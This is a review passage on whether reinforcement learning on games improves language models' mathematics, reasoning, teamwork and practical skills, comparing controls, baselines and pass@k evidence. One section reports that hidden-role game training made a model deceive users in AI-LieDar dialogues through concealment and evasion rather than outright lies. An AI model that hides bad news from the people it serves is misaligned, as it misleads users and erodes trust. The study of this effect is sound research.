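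This stage raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 62.5 to 64.9. The same model playing the same games reached 62.7 with the older running averages, so most of the gain depended on the new estimate. The other three models gained 0.3 to 2.8 points.

Nobody can yet say how much of this second gain requires games, because the self-play stage has no non-game control. A program could reward the student for solving problems with known answers, as developers do in ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, although *GameSmith* states that such problems have no further use at this point. Training the same distilled model this way, with the same computing time, would provide the missing comparison. The reported results also slightly favour self-play, because the team selected which saved version of each self-play model to report but tested the distilled models only at the end of their training.

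### Games without an opponent

The gains from game training do not seem to depend on learning to anticipate another player, because games for one player also produce them. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) took a model that reads both images and text and trained it on simple arcade-like games with reinforcement learning. The model improved on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, and on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, although its training contained no equations, diagrams or worked solutions. The team reports that the model also outperformed models trained specifically on visual reasoning problems.

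Only one of the two games in the preprint *Play to Generalize* (2025) has an opponent. It is a version of Snake with two snakes, in which one wins when the other dies. In the other game, the model sees two images of an object and must work out how far it has turned, using another pair with a known angle as an example. The team chose Snake to train reasoning and rotation to train perception. A gain from training on both games therefore can't be credited to competition, and better perception alone could help with a mathematics problem that depends on reading a figure.

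*Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about games instead of playing them. The team used language models to write the code for 30 games, along with templates for the questions. In Sokoban, for example, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and the model might be asked where the player will be after moving left, up, down and down. A program finds the answer by running the game's code, so the team can produce as many questions as it wants. The answers are as easy to check as the result of a match, but the model never has to choose a move that an opponent will try to exploit.

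After training on 5,000 such questions, three image-reading models improved by an average of 1.90 to 2.65 points across seven general tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 6.3 points on new questions about the training games, 3.4 on questions about ten unfamiliar games and 2.65 on the general tests. We would expect the gains to shrink in this way if some of the improvement were specific to games and some more general.

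Tong and colleagues also trained the same model on three sets of 8,000 mathematics and geometry problems. These raised its average on the general tests by 1.59, 1.92 and 2.87 points, compared with 2.37 for the 5,000 game questions. The game questions were therefore about as useful as the mathematics problems, even though the tests include a good deal of mathematics. The ranking of the sets is less certain, because the model's average after game training is 52.65 in one of the paper's tables and 52.31 in another, so a difference of half a point between two sets means little. Combining the game questions with the best of the mathematics sets gave the largest gain, 3.29 points, but also used the most training examples.

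*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with mathematics. The team rebuilt hundreds of mazes, puzzles, arcade games and survival games as grids of text characters with named actions, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks at once. Most of them are for a single player. The model may have to avoid monsters, but it never faces an opponent that learns along with it. On new instances of the training tasks, its average reward rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

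For comparison, the team trained two more copies of the model, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. The team tested all the copies on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems that include algebra, geometry and logic puzzles.

| Training | Reasoning Gym score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.29% |
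| 100 game tasks | 63.48% |

Most of the 7.44-point gain from game training also appeared after mathematics training. Game training led by 1.19 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts for the choice of test problems but not for random variation in training, and the team trained only one model of each kind. The lead also depended on the limit on response length. Mathematics training was ahead at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens (fragments of words), the difference was inconclusive at 16,000, and game training led only at 32,000.

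The mathematics control may also have had too few problems. It reused the same 100 throughout, whereas the game program can generate a new maze each time. Each update used 32 groups of attempts, so over 100 updates each problem would come up about 32 times. The score on the training problems rose quickly and then levelled off. New mathematics problems might well have closed the gap of 1.19 points.

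Reasoning Gym is also similar to the training games. Eight of its 31 tasks are games, and three resemble the grid puzzles of ARC. With a 16,000-token response limit, game training added 14.7 points on the ARC-style puzzles and 12.2 on the games, but less than 3 each on geometry and the tasks labelled cognition. A model trained on grids of characters has an obvious advantage on grid puzzles, but this can't explain all the gains, since scores on algebra and on problems about networks each rose by more than 8 points.

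The results on more distant tests are in an appendix. MathArena consists of recent math competition problems, and SWE-bench tests how well a model repairs real software.

| Test | Before game training | After | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena | 78.55% | 78.42% | −0.14 (−2.46 to 2.19) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.60% | 7.20% | −2.40 (−4.80 to 0.00) |
| SWE-bench Pro, 576 tasks | 7.99% | 8.85% | +0.87 (−1.56 to 3.30) |

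None of these changes is clearly different from zero. Qwen3.5-4B was already good at competition mathematics before the game training, which did not make it better. This fits the self-play results of Liu and colleagues, where models that had already received further training gained least. The software tests, however, left plenty of room for improvement, and software repair proceeds step by step like a game, with each action changing what the model sees next. The lack of a clear gain there is therefore evidence against broad transfer.

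These experiments show that a game does not need an opponent to improve a model's scores on other tests. Opponents may still help, since none of the three teams ran the same game with and without one. In Kuhn poker, the choice of opponent made a large difference. A useful experiment would train two copies of a model on the same maze, one with a scripted monster and the other with a monster controlled by a copy of itself, and then compare them on problems without mazes or monsters.

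### Abilities the model already had

Training can raise a model's mathematics score even when the reward contains no information about mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

Shao and colleagues argue that training on random rewards strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. Random rewards should push a model in no particular direction on average, but the training algorithm limits how far each update can change the probability of a word, and in their account the effects of this limit do not cancel out. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing computer code, which it cannot run, and it tends to be right more often when it does. During training, the share of its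 answers with such code rose from 65 per cent to more than 90, even when the rewards were meaningless. The training had made more frequent a useful habit that the model already had. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the habit, often gained nothing from the same training.

A reward for winning at poker is not random, but it contains no information about algebra, so it might raise an algebra score in the same way a random reward can. Liu and colleagues' poker run against an opponent making random moves collapsed, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility, because the run also used a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a different training method.

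Memorised test questions are another possible cause. Mingqi Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question. The model completed more than half of the questions word for word. It could not do this with a test published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random ones did not. These results make MATH-500 a poor test of whether Qwen models learned anything from games. They cast less doubt on Reasoning Gym, which uses a program to generate its problems.

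A different way to look for existing abilities is to let the untrained model try many times. Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are right, the estimate is:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts are wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent.

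Suppose an untrained model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and a harder one 5 per cent of the time. Its average on a single attempt is 17.5 per cent. After training, it solves the first problem 80 per cent of the time and never solves the second, so its average rises to 40. With 64 attempts at each problem, though, the untrained model almost certainly solves the first and has a 96 per cent chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only one of the two. The training made the model more reliable and reduced the range of problems it could solve. (These numbers are invented.)

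In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Across mathematics, programming and visual problems, models trained by reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their base models caught up and often overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Distillation, however, in which a student model copies a stronger one, could add solutions that the student lacked. *GameSmith*'s distilled students may therefore have learned something new, but if so, it came from the teacher's reasoning.

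Later work disputes both the measure and the conclusion. Given hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a numerical answer by luck or through faulty reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if another model also judged its reasoning correct (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). By that standard, the trained model kept its lead over the original model even when both had many attempts. Researchers at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that most training runs are too short to add new abilities. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 updates on a wide mixture of problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model then succeeded on some tasks that the original model had failed on every attempt.

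The dispute is therefore partly about the length and variety of training. The game experiments were fairly short, with 400 updates for Liu and colleagues and 100 for the *GlyphBench* model. They also provide little evidence about how the models perform when given many attempts at each problem. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report pass@3 on Reasoning Gym, where the mathematics-trained model scored 74.74 per cent and the game-trained one 74.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The game-trained model was right more often on each attempt but did not solve more distinct problems. Three attempts are far too few to settle whether the games taught either game-trained model anything new.

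Language models have read a lot about chess, but many small ones play it badly. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Dongyoon Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to choose moves. A separate chess network graded every move, which gave the models much more information than a win or a loss would. The models improved at first, then levelled off far below expert strength. The team attributes the plateau mainly to the models' poor grasp of chess before training, which reinforcement learning could not fully make up for.

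AlphaZero learned chess from scratch, but the language models had far less training, and with that amount they seem to have relied on prior knowledge. Transfer may also depend on prior knowledge. In *GameSmith*, Mistral-Nemo began with the weakest mathematics, averaging 16.1 on the five tests, and copying the generated games raised its average by only 1.1 points. The other three models began between 32 and 38 and gained between 8 and 14. If games draw on mathematical ability a model already has, a model with little of it should gain little. Four models are too few to establish this pattern, and Mistral-Nemo may have responded poorly to training for other reasons, since it gained only 3.5 points even from the control that contained mathematics problems.

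Elicitation can still be valuable. A user who asks a question once gets far more from a model that is right 80 per cent of the time than from one that is right 5 per cent of the time, particularly if the user can't tell which answers are correct. But elicitation is limited by what the model learned earlier. A forecaster who expects games to keep adding ability beyond that limit needs evidence from problems the original model could not solve in any reasonable number of attempts.

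### A low starting score

Reinforcement-learning studies have often understated how well models performed before training. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu, 2025) compared the starting scores in several prominent papers with scores that others had obtained for the same models. Many of the papers reported lower scores, and in some the difference was large enough to eliminate the claimed improvement. The random-reward study by Shao and colleagues was among those criticised, so part of its 21.4-point gain may also reflect a low starting score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts, random seeds and even hardware could change results on small competition tests, and that many reported gains shrank under standardised evaluation.

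The game studies report different starting scores for the same model. *GameSmith* measured untrained Qwen3-4B-Base at 63.2 per cent on MATH-500, lower than *Stratagem* did and about 10 points lower than Liu and colleagues did. After game training, the scores were much closer, at 78.2 per cent for Liu and colleagues' model and 79.4 per cent for the distilled *GameSmith* model. The reported gains are 4.8 and 16.2 points, and nearly all of the difference between them comes from the starting scores.

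*GameSmith*'s results contain another sign that its base models scored below their ability. On a logic test about the order of three objects, untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scored 51.1 per cent, while the version trained to answer without reasoning scored 64.0. With five objects, the scores were 38.4 and 46.5. Reasoning should help on such problems, so the most likely explanation is that the base model often didn't finish or didn't give its answer in a usable form. The untrained 8B model scored 51.1 per cent at tracking shuffled objects, compared with 74.2 for the smaller 4B model, a gap that is hard to explain by ability. *GameSmith*'s largest gains were on logic, where the starting scores look least reliable.

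The gain reported in *GlyphBench* may come from the trained model finishing more of its answers. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the untrained model ran out of space in 22.55 per cent of its responses and the game-trained model in 6.54 per cent. The game-trained model therefore finished 16 more responses in every hundred, and its score was 7.44 points higher. If just under half of those extra responses were correct, they would account for the entire gain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues reply that training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this cannot explain why game training did better than either. That is a fair defence of the 1.19-point lead over mathematics, but finishing more answers could still explain the larger gain over the untrained model.

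A higher token limit alone would probably not have solved the untrained model's problem. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens increased its score by 10 points, but raising it again to 32,000 added less than 2. Many of the unfinished responses may have been repeating the same reasoning, in which case learning to stop was a real improvement. But learning to stop is different from learning to plan, and a team could check for it by training a model only to reach an answer within the limit.

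A low starting score cannot explain a difference between two trained models, provided that both give their answers in a usable form. The comparisons safest from this objection are therefore the ones with smaller differences. In *GameSmith*, training on games beat training on non-game problems by 1.7 to 3.3 points on three models but fell 5.8 points short on the fourth. In *GlyphBench*, training on games beat training on mathematics by 1.19 points. Liu and colleagues found a larger lead for self-play over copying, which a low starting score cannot explain either. But the copying model had also practised games, so that lead cannot show that games were better than other problems.

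### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | What tests it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Any reasoning practice would do | The same teacher solving non-game problems in *GameSmith*; mathematics and code training in *GlyphBench* | Mostly. It covers about nine tenths of the distillation gain on Qwen3-4B-Base. Games keep a small lead on three of four models. |
| Any game would do, with or without an opponent | Questions about games in *Game-RL*; mostly single-player tasks in *GlyphBench* | Yes, for gains on visual tests and puzzles. It does not explain why the choice of opponent mattered so much at Kuhn poker. |
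| The model already had the ability | Random rewards; pass@*k* with many attempts; models with weak mathematics; chess training | Probably, for much of the gain in mathematics. A pass@*k* test with hundreds of attempts on game-trained models would be more decisive. |
| The starting score was too low | Repeated measurements of the untrained model; comparisons between trained models | Yes, for part of the largest gains. It cannot explain the small leads over well-trained controls. |
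| Strategic reasoning transferred | The same game with and without an opponent that adapts, followed by tests outside games | Not established. Liu and colleagues' poker runs favour it, but their fixed and random opponents also disrupted training. |

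## Transfer to social play, teamwork and practical tasks

If strategic reasoning transfers, the effect should be clearer in tasks with other agents, such as debates, joint work and unfamiliar games of deception, than in mathematics.

### Learning to play with hidden roles

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained models on three games in which players talk, vote and conceal their roles. In Werewolves, two werewolves, who know each other's identity, secretly kill a player each night, and four villagers try to vote them out by day. One villager, the Seer, can check each night whether a particular player is a werewolf. In Undercover, four players share a secret word, such as "vacuum cleaner", and two others have a similar one, such as "lawn mower". In Insider, one player already knows the word that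 the others try to guess with yes-or-no questions.

The three held-out games are of the same general kind. In Spyfall, everyone except the spy knows the location. In Resistance, two spies sabotage missions, and in Chameleon, one player must give a plausible clue to a word without knowing it.

The models first learned to imitate the winning side in 292 games played by three stronger models. Reinforcement learning followed. The model controlled one player, frozen copies of the imitation model played its teammates, and Google's Gemma-3-27B played the other team. The reward depended only on which side won, apart from a penalty for unreadable actions. The program played each starting position eight times and judged every game against the other seven:

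advantage = (result − average of the eight results) ÷ standard deviation of the eight results

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the model wins six of the eight games, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each win then has an advantage of 0.58 and each loss has one of −1.73, so a loss from a position the model usually wins has three times the effect of a win.

In the tests, the model controlled a whole team against Gemma. The table gives win rates for Qwen3-4B.

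| Version of the model | Training games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with strategy guides written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Main run, 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Main run, 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Rerun, 180 updates | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Ten lighter runs, 240 updates (average) | 75.0% | 45.8% |

The gain on the training games is large and appeared in every run. On the held-out games, imitation added almost nothing, and the figure of 54.4 per cent for reinforcement learning may overstate the gain because it comes from the version of the model that did best on those games. The rerun peaked at 51.4 per cent after 60 updates and then fell below the imitation model. The ten runs that used half as many games per update are a fairer guide because the team tested them all at a fixed point. All ten finished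 above the imitation model, by about 6 points on average.

Two roles also account for much of the best result. After 180 updates, the model won 52 of its 60 games as the Resistance spies and 58 of 60 as the Chameleon, but only about 36 per cent of its games in the other four held-out roles. After another 60 updates, it won only 27 games as the spies and 40 as the Chameleon, which more than accounts for the overall decline. The share of missions on which the spies played a sabotage card fell from 98 to 60 per cent. One such card ruins a mission and three ruined missions win the game, so the spies' earlier success may have needed little insight into other players. By then some of the Chameleon's speech was nonsense. It once said "I need to eat some cheese" and guessed its own clue as the secret word.

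He and colleagues also ranked the models against nine others on a wider range of 17 competitive games. Reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's overall Elo rating by 42 points. Its rating on hidden-role games rose by 71 points, enough to turn an even match into one it would win about 60 per cent of the time. But the hidden-role category appears to include the three training games. Bargaining improved for the 1.7B and 32B models, while results in bluffing, social strategy and simple payoff-table games did not change significantly at any model size. The bluffing result is surprising, since concealment is central to all the training games.

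### Coordination and deception

The models became better at finding hidden players. On the held-out games, the share of votes for a hidden player rose from 47 per cent after imitation to 64 per cent after 180 updates. In Werewolves, the villagers also learned to vote together. They all chose the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, compared with 15 after imitation, and won 36 of those 37 games.

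Some of this coordination was very simple. In one game, the Seer announced that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted" and that this seemed suspicious. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word, so Shirley referred to herself by name. They voted out a werewolf, so the reward encouraged the copying. Agreeing on a vote is a useful skill in any voting game, but a villager can do it without working out what anyone else knows.

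After reinforcement learning, the model was better at finding hidden players when it faced a new opponent, but no better at hiding. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never met in training, its win rate across the six games rose from 40.8 to 57.2 per cent on the majority side and stayed at 37.5 per cent on the hidden side. Against Gemma, its win rate on the hidden side had risen from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent, so it had apparently learned what Gemma would believe. We would expect such a narrow skill from an agent that reasons well about one familiar opponent, or from one that has merely found habits that work against that opponent.

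### Deception outside the games

A study by He and colleagues tested whether a model trained on games of deception also deceives people outside those games. It used AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a product's faulty zipper. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna played the person talking to the assistant and judged the assistant's answers in 290 dialogues.

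| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning on the games made false statements less common, but concealment and evasion replaced them. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly. Someone who counted only false statements would wrongly conclude that the games had made the model more honest.

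The same shift occurred in the games themselves. Between imitation and 240 updates, the share of hidden players' speeches accusing someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22 to 40 per cent, and the share stating a known falsehood fell from 13 to 7 per cent. The other players can check a false claim about a past vote, but they can't easily disprove a suspicion. He and colleagues conclude that the preference for hard-to-refute deception carried over into the dialogues.

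That is plausible, but the test did not include a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on tasks without deception. The training also made the model take no action on about 4 per cent of its turns, compared with 0.1 per cent after imitation, so it may have become less forthcoming for reasons unrelated to lying. Still, the change is large enough to justify testing game-trained models for evasion as well as false statements.

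### Cooperative games and teams of models

Most games in this line of research are competitive, although much useful work is cooperative. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and earn points together by playing cards in the right order.

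Hanabi gives out rewards during the game, so training can assign credit turn by turn. SPIRAL, the self-play method in the experiment that opened this account, gives every turn in a game the same credit. Yuan and colleagues instead count only the rewards that come at or after a turn:

advantage of turn *k* = (rewards from turn *k* to the end) − (average of this quantity for the same role)

Suppose a player's three turns earn 1, 0 and 1 points. The total rewards from each turn to the end of the game are then 2, 1 and 1. Subtracting the average for that role, say 1.2, gives advantages of 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. The last turn gets a negative advantage even though it earned a point, because the average also includes early turns, which have more of the game left. Over many games this should add noise to training but not bias it.

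The team tested the models on larger games similar to those used in training, with scores scaled so that 100 is the best possible result. On a larger version of Hanabi, a cooperative game, a model trained on all three games scored 36.8, while a model trained only on the two competitive games scored 11.5, so competitive training was a poor substitute for cooperative training. But adding Hanabi to the training also raised the score at Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, from 30.0 to 54.6, so cooperative training seems to have helped with a competitive game too.

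Yuan and colleagues then put the models into two existing systems in which several copies of a model answer questions together. In MAD, the copies debate opposing answers before a judge. In AutoGen, they cooperate, with one proposing an answer and another responding. The table gives average scores on seven tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Working alone | Debating (MAD) | Cooperating (AutoGen) |
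|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker only | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi only | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The model trained on all three games gained 3.5 points in debate and 3.0 in cooperation, compared with 2.1 when it worked alone. This could mean that the games taught it to work with others, but the team used different marking software for models working alone and models working together. On AQUA, a set of algebra problems, the original model scored 39.8 per cent alone and 80.7 per cent in debate. Debate is unlikely to double a model's ability at algebra, so the scores for models working alone may be too low, which makes the gains hard to compare across settings.

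The differences within each setting are better evidence that the kind of game matters. In debate, the two models trained on a competitive game did better than the Hanabi model. In cooperation, the Hanabi model beat the tic-tac-toe model but only tied with the poker model. Yuan and colleagues argue that training on cooperative games is necessary for cooperative work, because a model trained on both competitive games scored 80.3 in AutoGen, 1.8 points below the model trained on all three games. But nearly three quarters of that gap comes from three math competition problems, two from AIME and one from AMC.

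The team's analysis of mistakes gives some further support. In debates on graduate-level science questions, failures such as ignoring another agent's contribution or wandering off the task fell by 11.5 per cent, while formatting mistakes and similar faults fell by about 7 per cent. The model's written reasoning also contains suggestive parallels. In Hanabi, it responded to a teammate's hint by writing, "Maybe they want me to play this card?" In AutoGen, it noted that its partner had not ended the conversation and inferred that the partner might be unsure of its answer.

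### Why fixed opponents help in one study and harm in another

Yuan and colleagues found that training against a fixed opponent was harmful, as in the SPIRAL experiment. A model that practised Kuhn poker against a perfect player scored zero on every game except poker. But in the hidden-role games used by He and colleagues, training against a fixed Gemma gave the best results, while self-play reached only 42.8 per cent on the held-out games before it collapsed at around 90 updates.

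The difference may come from what the model could learn from each opponent. Against a perfect player of a zero-sum game, all the sensible choices earn the same reward on average. For instance, if the opponent calls with the right frequency, bluffing with a Jack earns as much as checking, so a model can't learn from the rewards when to bluff. Gemma was beatable, and the imitation model already won 56.7 per cent of its training games against it. A well-chosen fixed opponent can therefore provide evenly matched games, as self-play does, but the model may learn to exploit that particular opponent.

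### Gains in one environment and losses in others

Practical work often has no opponent. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle; ALFWorld, which involves household chores; and SciWorld, which involves laboratory tasks. The model first needed some training on demonstrations, because without it the model almost never succeeded at the laboratory tasks.

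The table shows the results. The length of the description is the average number of characters the model had to read at each step. The number of steps measures how hard the tasks were to finish, since the team counted every failure as 50 steps. The last column averages the changes in the three other environments.

| Training environment | Length of description | Average steps | Change in success there | Average change elsewhere |
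|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 points | −6.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 points | −4.7 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 points | −3.7 points |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 points | −2.2 points |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell. When the paper describes one environment as generalising better than another, it means the model's scores elsewhere fell less after training in that environment. After training on household chores, for example, the model's success rate in the laboratory fell from 18.0 to 10.0 per cent, although the two environments have similar tasks.

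Liu, Guan and colleagues conclude that training in an environment harms performance elsewhere less when the environment gives the agent more information to process and requires more planning. Realism did not matter much, since the abstract box puzzle was less harmful than the household simulation. But four environments are very few for finding such a pattern, and SciWorld could have done the least harm because the model learned the least there. To check this second possibility, the team trained the model for longer in SciWorld. The model's gain there doubled to 41.8 points, and its average loss elsewhere rose to 4.0 points. That loss was still smaller than the one from training in WebShop, where the model also gained less.

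The team also tested one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant text to the descriptions, such as a remark about the colour of a wall. This gave the model more to ignore without changing the tasks. Performance in other environments improved in 11 of 15 comparisons. In one case, adding the text to shop training raised the success rate at household chores from 17.0 to 25.8 per cent, above the 21.9 per cent measured before any of this training. Adding irrelevant text is easy, and the experiment is better evidence about cause than a ranking of four environments.

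Written reasoning also helped skills transfer, though it could reduce gains on the training task. After training on household chores, the model succeeded on 30.5 per cent of shopping tasks if it had been allowed to reason before acting, but only 1.0 per cent if it had not. When trained and tested on Sokoban, it gained 35.7 points with reasoning and 60.7 without.

### Mixing games with mathematics

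Developers could try to limit such losses by training on several kinds of task at once. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and three games: choosing actions from a table of payoffs, tic-tac-toe, and Who's the Spy, a hidden-role game. They compared ordinary mixed training, where each update combines all the tasks, with rotating through the tasks and updating the model on one at a time.

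For two tasks, the network's numbers θ after one update on each are approximately:

θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

g₁ and g₂ are the directions in which each task's error rises fastest, and η is the size of a step. Mixed training produces only the first two terms. The last term appears because the second update starts from a network that the first has changed, and H₂ describes how g₂ depends on the network. Lyu and colleagues show that, averaged over the order of the tasks, this term favours networks on which g₁ and g₂ point in similar directions. But the term contains η², and η is small, so the benefit may come mainly from keeping the rewards of different tasks separate, which the method also does.

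The team tested the models on two broad knowledge tests, a sentence-writing test called CommonGen and SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | Average of four tests |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| Mathematics only | 52.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 56.3 |
| Mathematics and three games, mixed | 53.0 |
| Mathematics and three games, in rotation | 57.4 |

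Lyu and colleagues report that the average score rises from 42.00 to 57.39 when they add games to mathematics training and train in rotation. The first figure seems to be an arithmetic error, because the four scores after mathematics training average 52.5. The corrected gain is about 5 points, most of which came from tic-tac-toe alone.

Little of the improvement was in social reasoning. Two thirds of the gain over the untrained model came from CommonGen, a test of writing sentences that contain given words. The SocialIQA score rose only from 75.4 to 75.6, and training on Who's the Spy alone lowered it to 74.9. The smaller 1.5B model's SocialIQA score rose from 27.6 to 65.9 after training on mathematics alone, which looks more like learning to answer in the required form than learning about people.

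### From Diplomacy to customer support

The boldest claim about practical work comes from Duffy (2026), the chief executive and a founder of Good Start Labs, in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*. He reports that the company trained Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, a board game about the First World War in which players negotiate alliances and may break them. He says the model improved by more than 10 per cent on other games, such as Hanabi and Wordle, and also did better on Tau2, a test of customer-support conversations, and AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial operations such as equipment maintenance.

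Duffy's explanation is that Diplomacy and customer support both require keeping track of context, communicating strategically and adjusting when priorities change. This is reasonable, but many kinds of training would give a model practice at long conversations with changing requirements. The article describes no model trained for the same time on ordinary conversations or on a game without opponents, so the model may just have become more reliable at following instructions over many turns. The article also describes no repeated runs, and a company that sells game-based training has an interest in the result. The claim deserves an independent test, particularly since most of the better-documented gains occurred in tasks much closer to the training games.

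### How closely the interaction must match

In the social play and teamwork results, transfer was usually strongest between tasks with the same structure of interaction, meaning who knows what, whose aims agree and what the players do on each turn. Hidden-role training helped most with other hidden-role games, and cooperative Hanabi helped most with a larger version of Hanabi. Wenyue Hua and colleagues (2026), whom He and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern when they trained models separately in six two-party settings, including price bargaining and meeting scheduling. Training in one setting helped most with others that had a similar structure.

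But resemblance between two tasks does not guarantee transfer, as the losses between household chores and laboratory work show. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) measured transfer among 15 roles in nine games, most of them cooperative. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on successful transcripts of each role, without reinforcement learning, and tested every copy on all 15 roles.

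Training on games about grids and exploration often helped with word games such as Taboo. Transfer frequently worked in only one direction. For example, training a model to guide a partner who is redrawing a grid raised its score by 20 points on a second task, which was to describe a grid so that a partner could pick it out of three. Training on the second task lowered the score on the first by 12.9 points.

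These results are somewhat uncertain because each test had only 20 held-out games, so a single game can change a score by 5 points. Some of the largest gains also seem to come from learning to follow the rules. For example, all 15 copies improved by 77 to 90 points at answering yes-or-no questions in a guessing game, whichever role they had practised. The grid results are less likely to have this problem, since the model completed the same share of those games before and after training.

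The team's clearest exception to matching came from a single game, a cooperative version of Taboo. Training as the player who gives clues lowered the score for guessing by 13.3 points, and training as the guesser lowered the score for giving clues by 12.5. The two players share a goal and a conversation, but the clue-giver knows the word and must avoid saying it, while the guesser has to work it out and say it.

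## How current models handle games and conflicts that are new to them

Most of the experiments so far compared a language model before and after game training. Another approach is to test a finished model, such as the one behind a commercial chatbot, on a game it has not seen before. This can show whether the model can handle new tasks, which is part of what people mean by general ability, but not where the ability came from. The companies behind the leading models do not disclose their training environments, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has practised thousands of games or none. Outsiders also have no copy of the model trained without games to compare it with.

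A game can have new rules and still belong to a kind that a model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes giving Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some of the foundation's older puzzles as grids of numbers. In its reasoning, the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for. It had probably seen many such puzzles in training.

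### Games written by a language model

For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o1 to invent 1,000 unfamiliar two-player games, writing a rulebook and code for each. In the resulting benchmark, gg-bench, language models play against programs that learned these games by self-play. The team saved four versions of each program during its training and kept a game only if one version beat another in more than 80 per cent of their matches. The losing version became the language models' opponent, so every opponent can be beaten. Of the 1,000 games, 126 passed this test and the earlier checks for faulty code.

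In a game called Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13 and may not claim a square next to a claimed one. A player who cannot move loses. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's moves on the other side of the line. Whenever the opponent has a legal move, its mirror image is legal too, so the opponent runs out of moves first. A model could work this out by reasoning about the opponent's replies, but mirroring is a well-known trick in puzzles of this kind and could have appeared in its training data. A game with new rules therefore doesn't necessarily require a new strategy.

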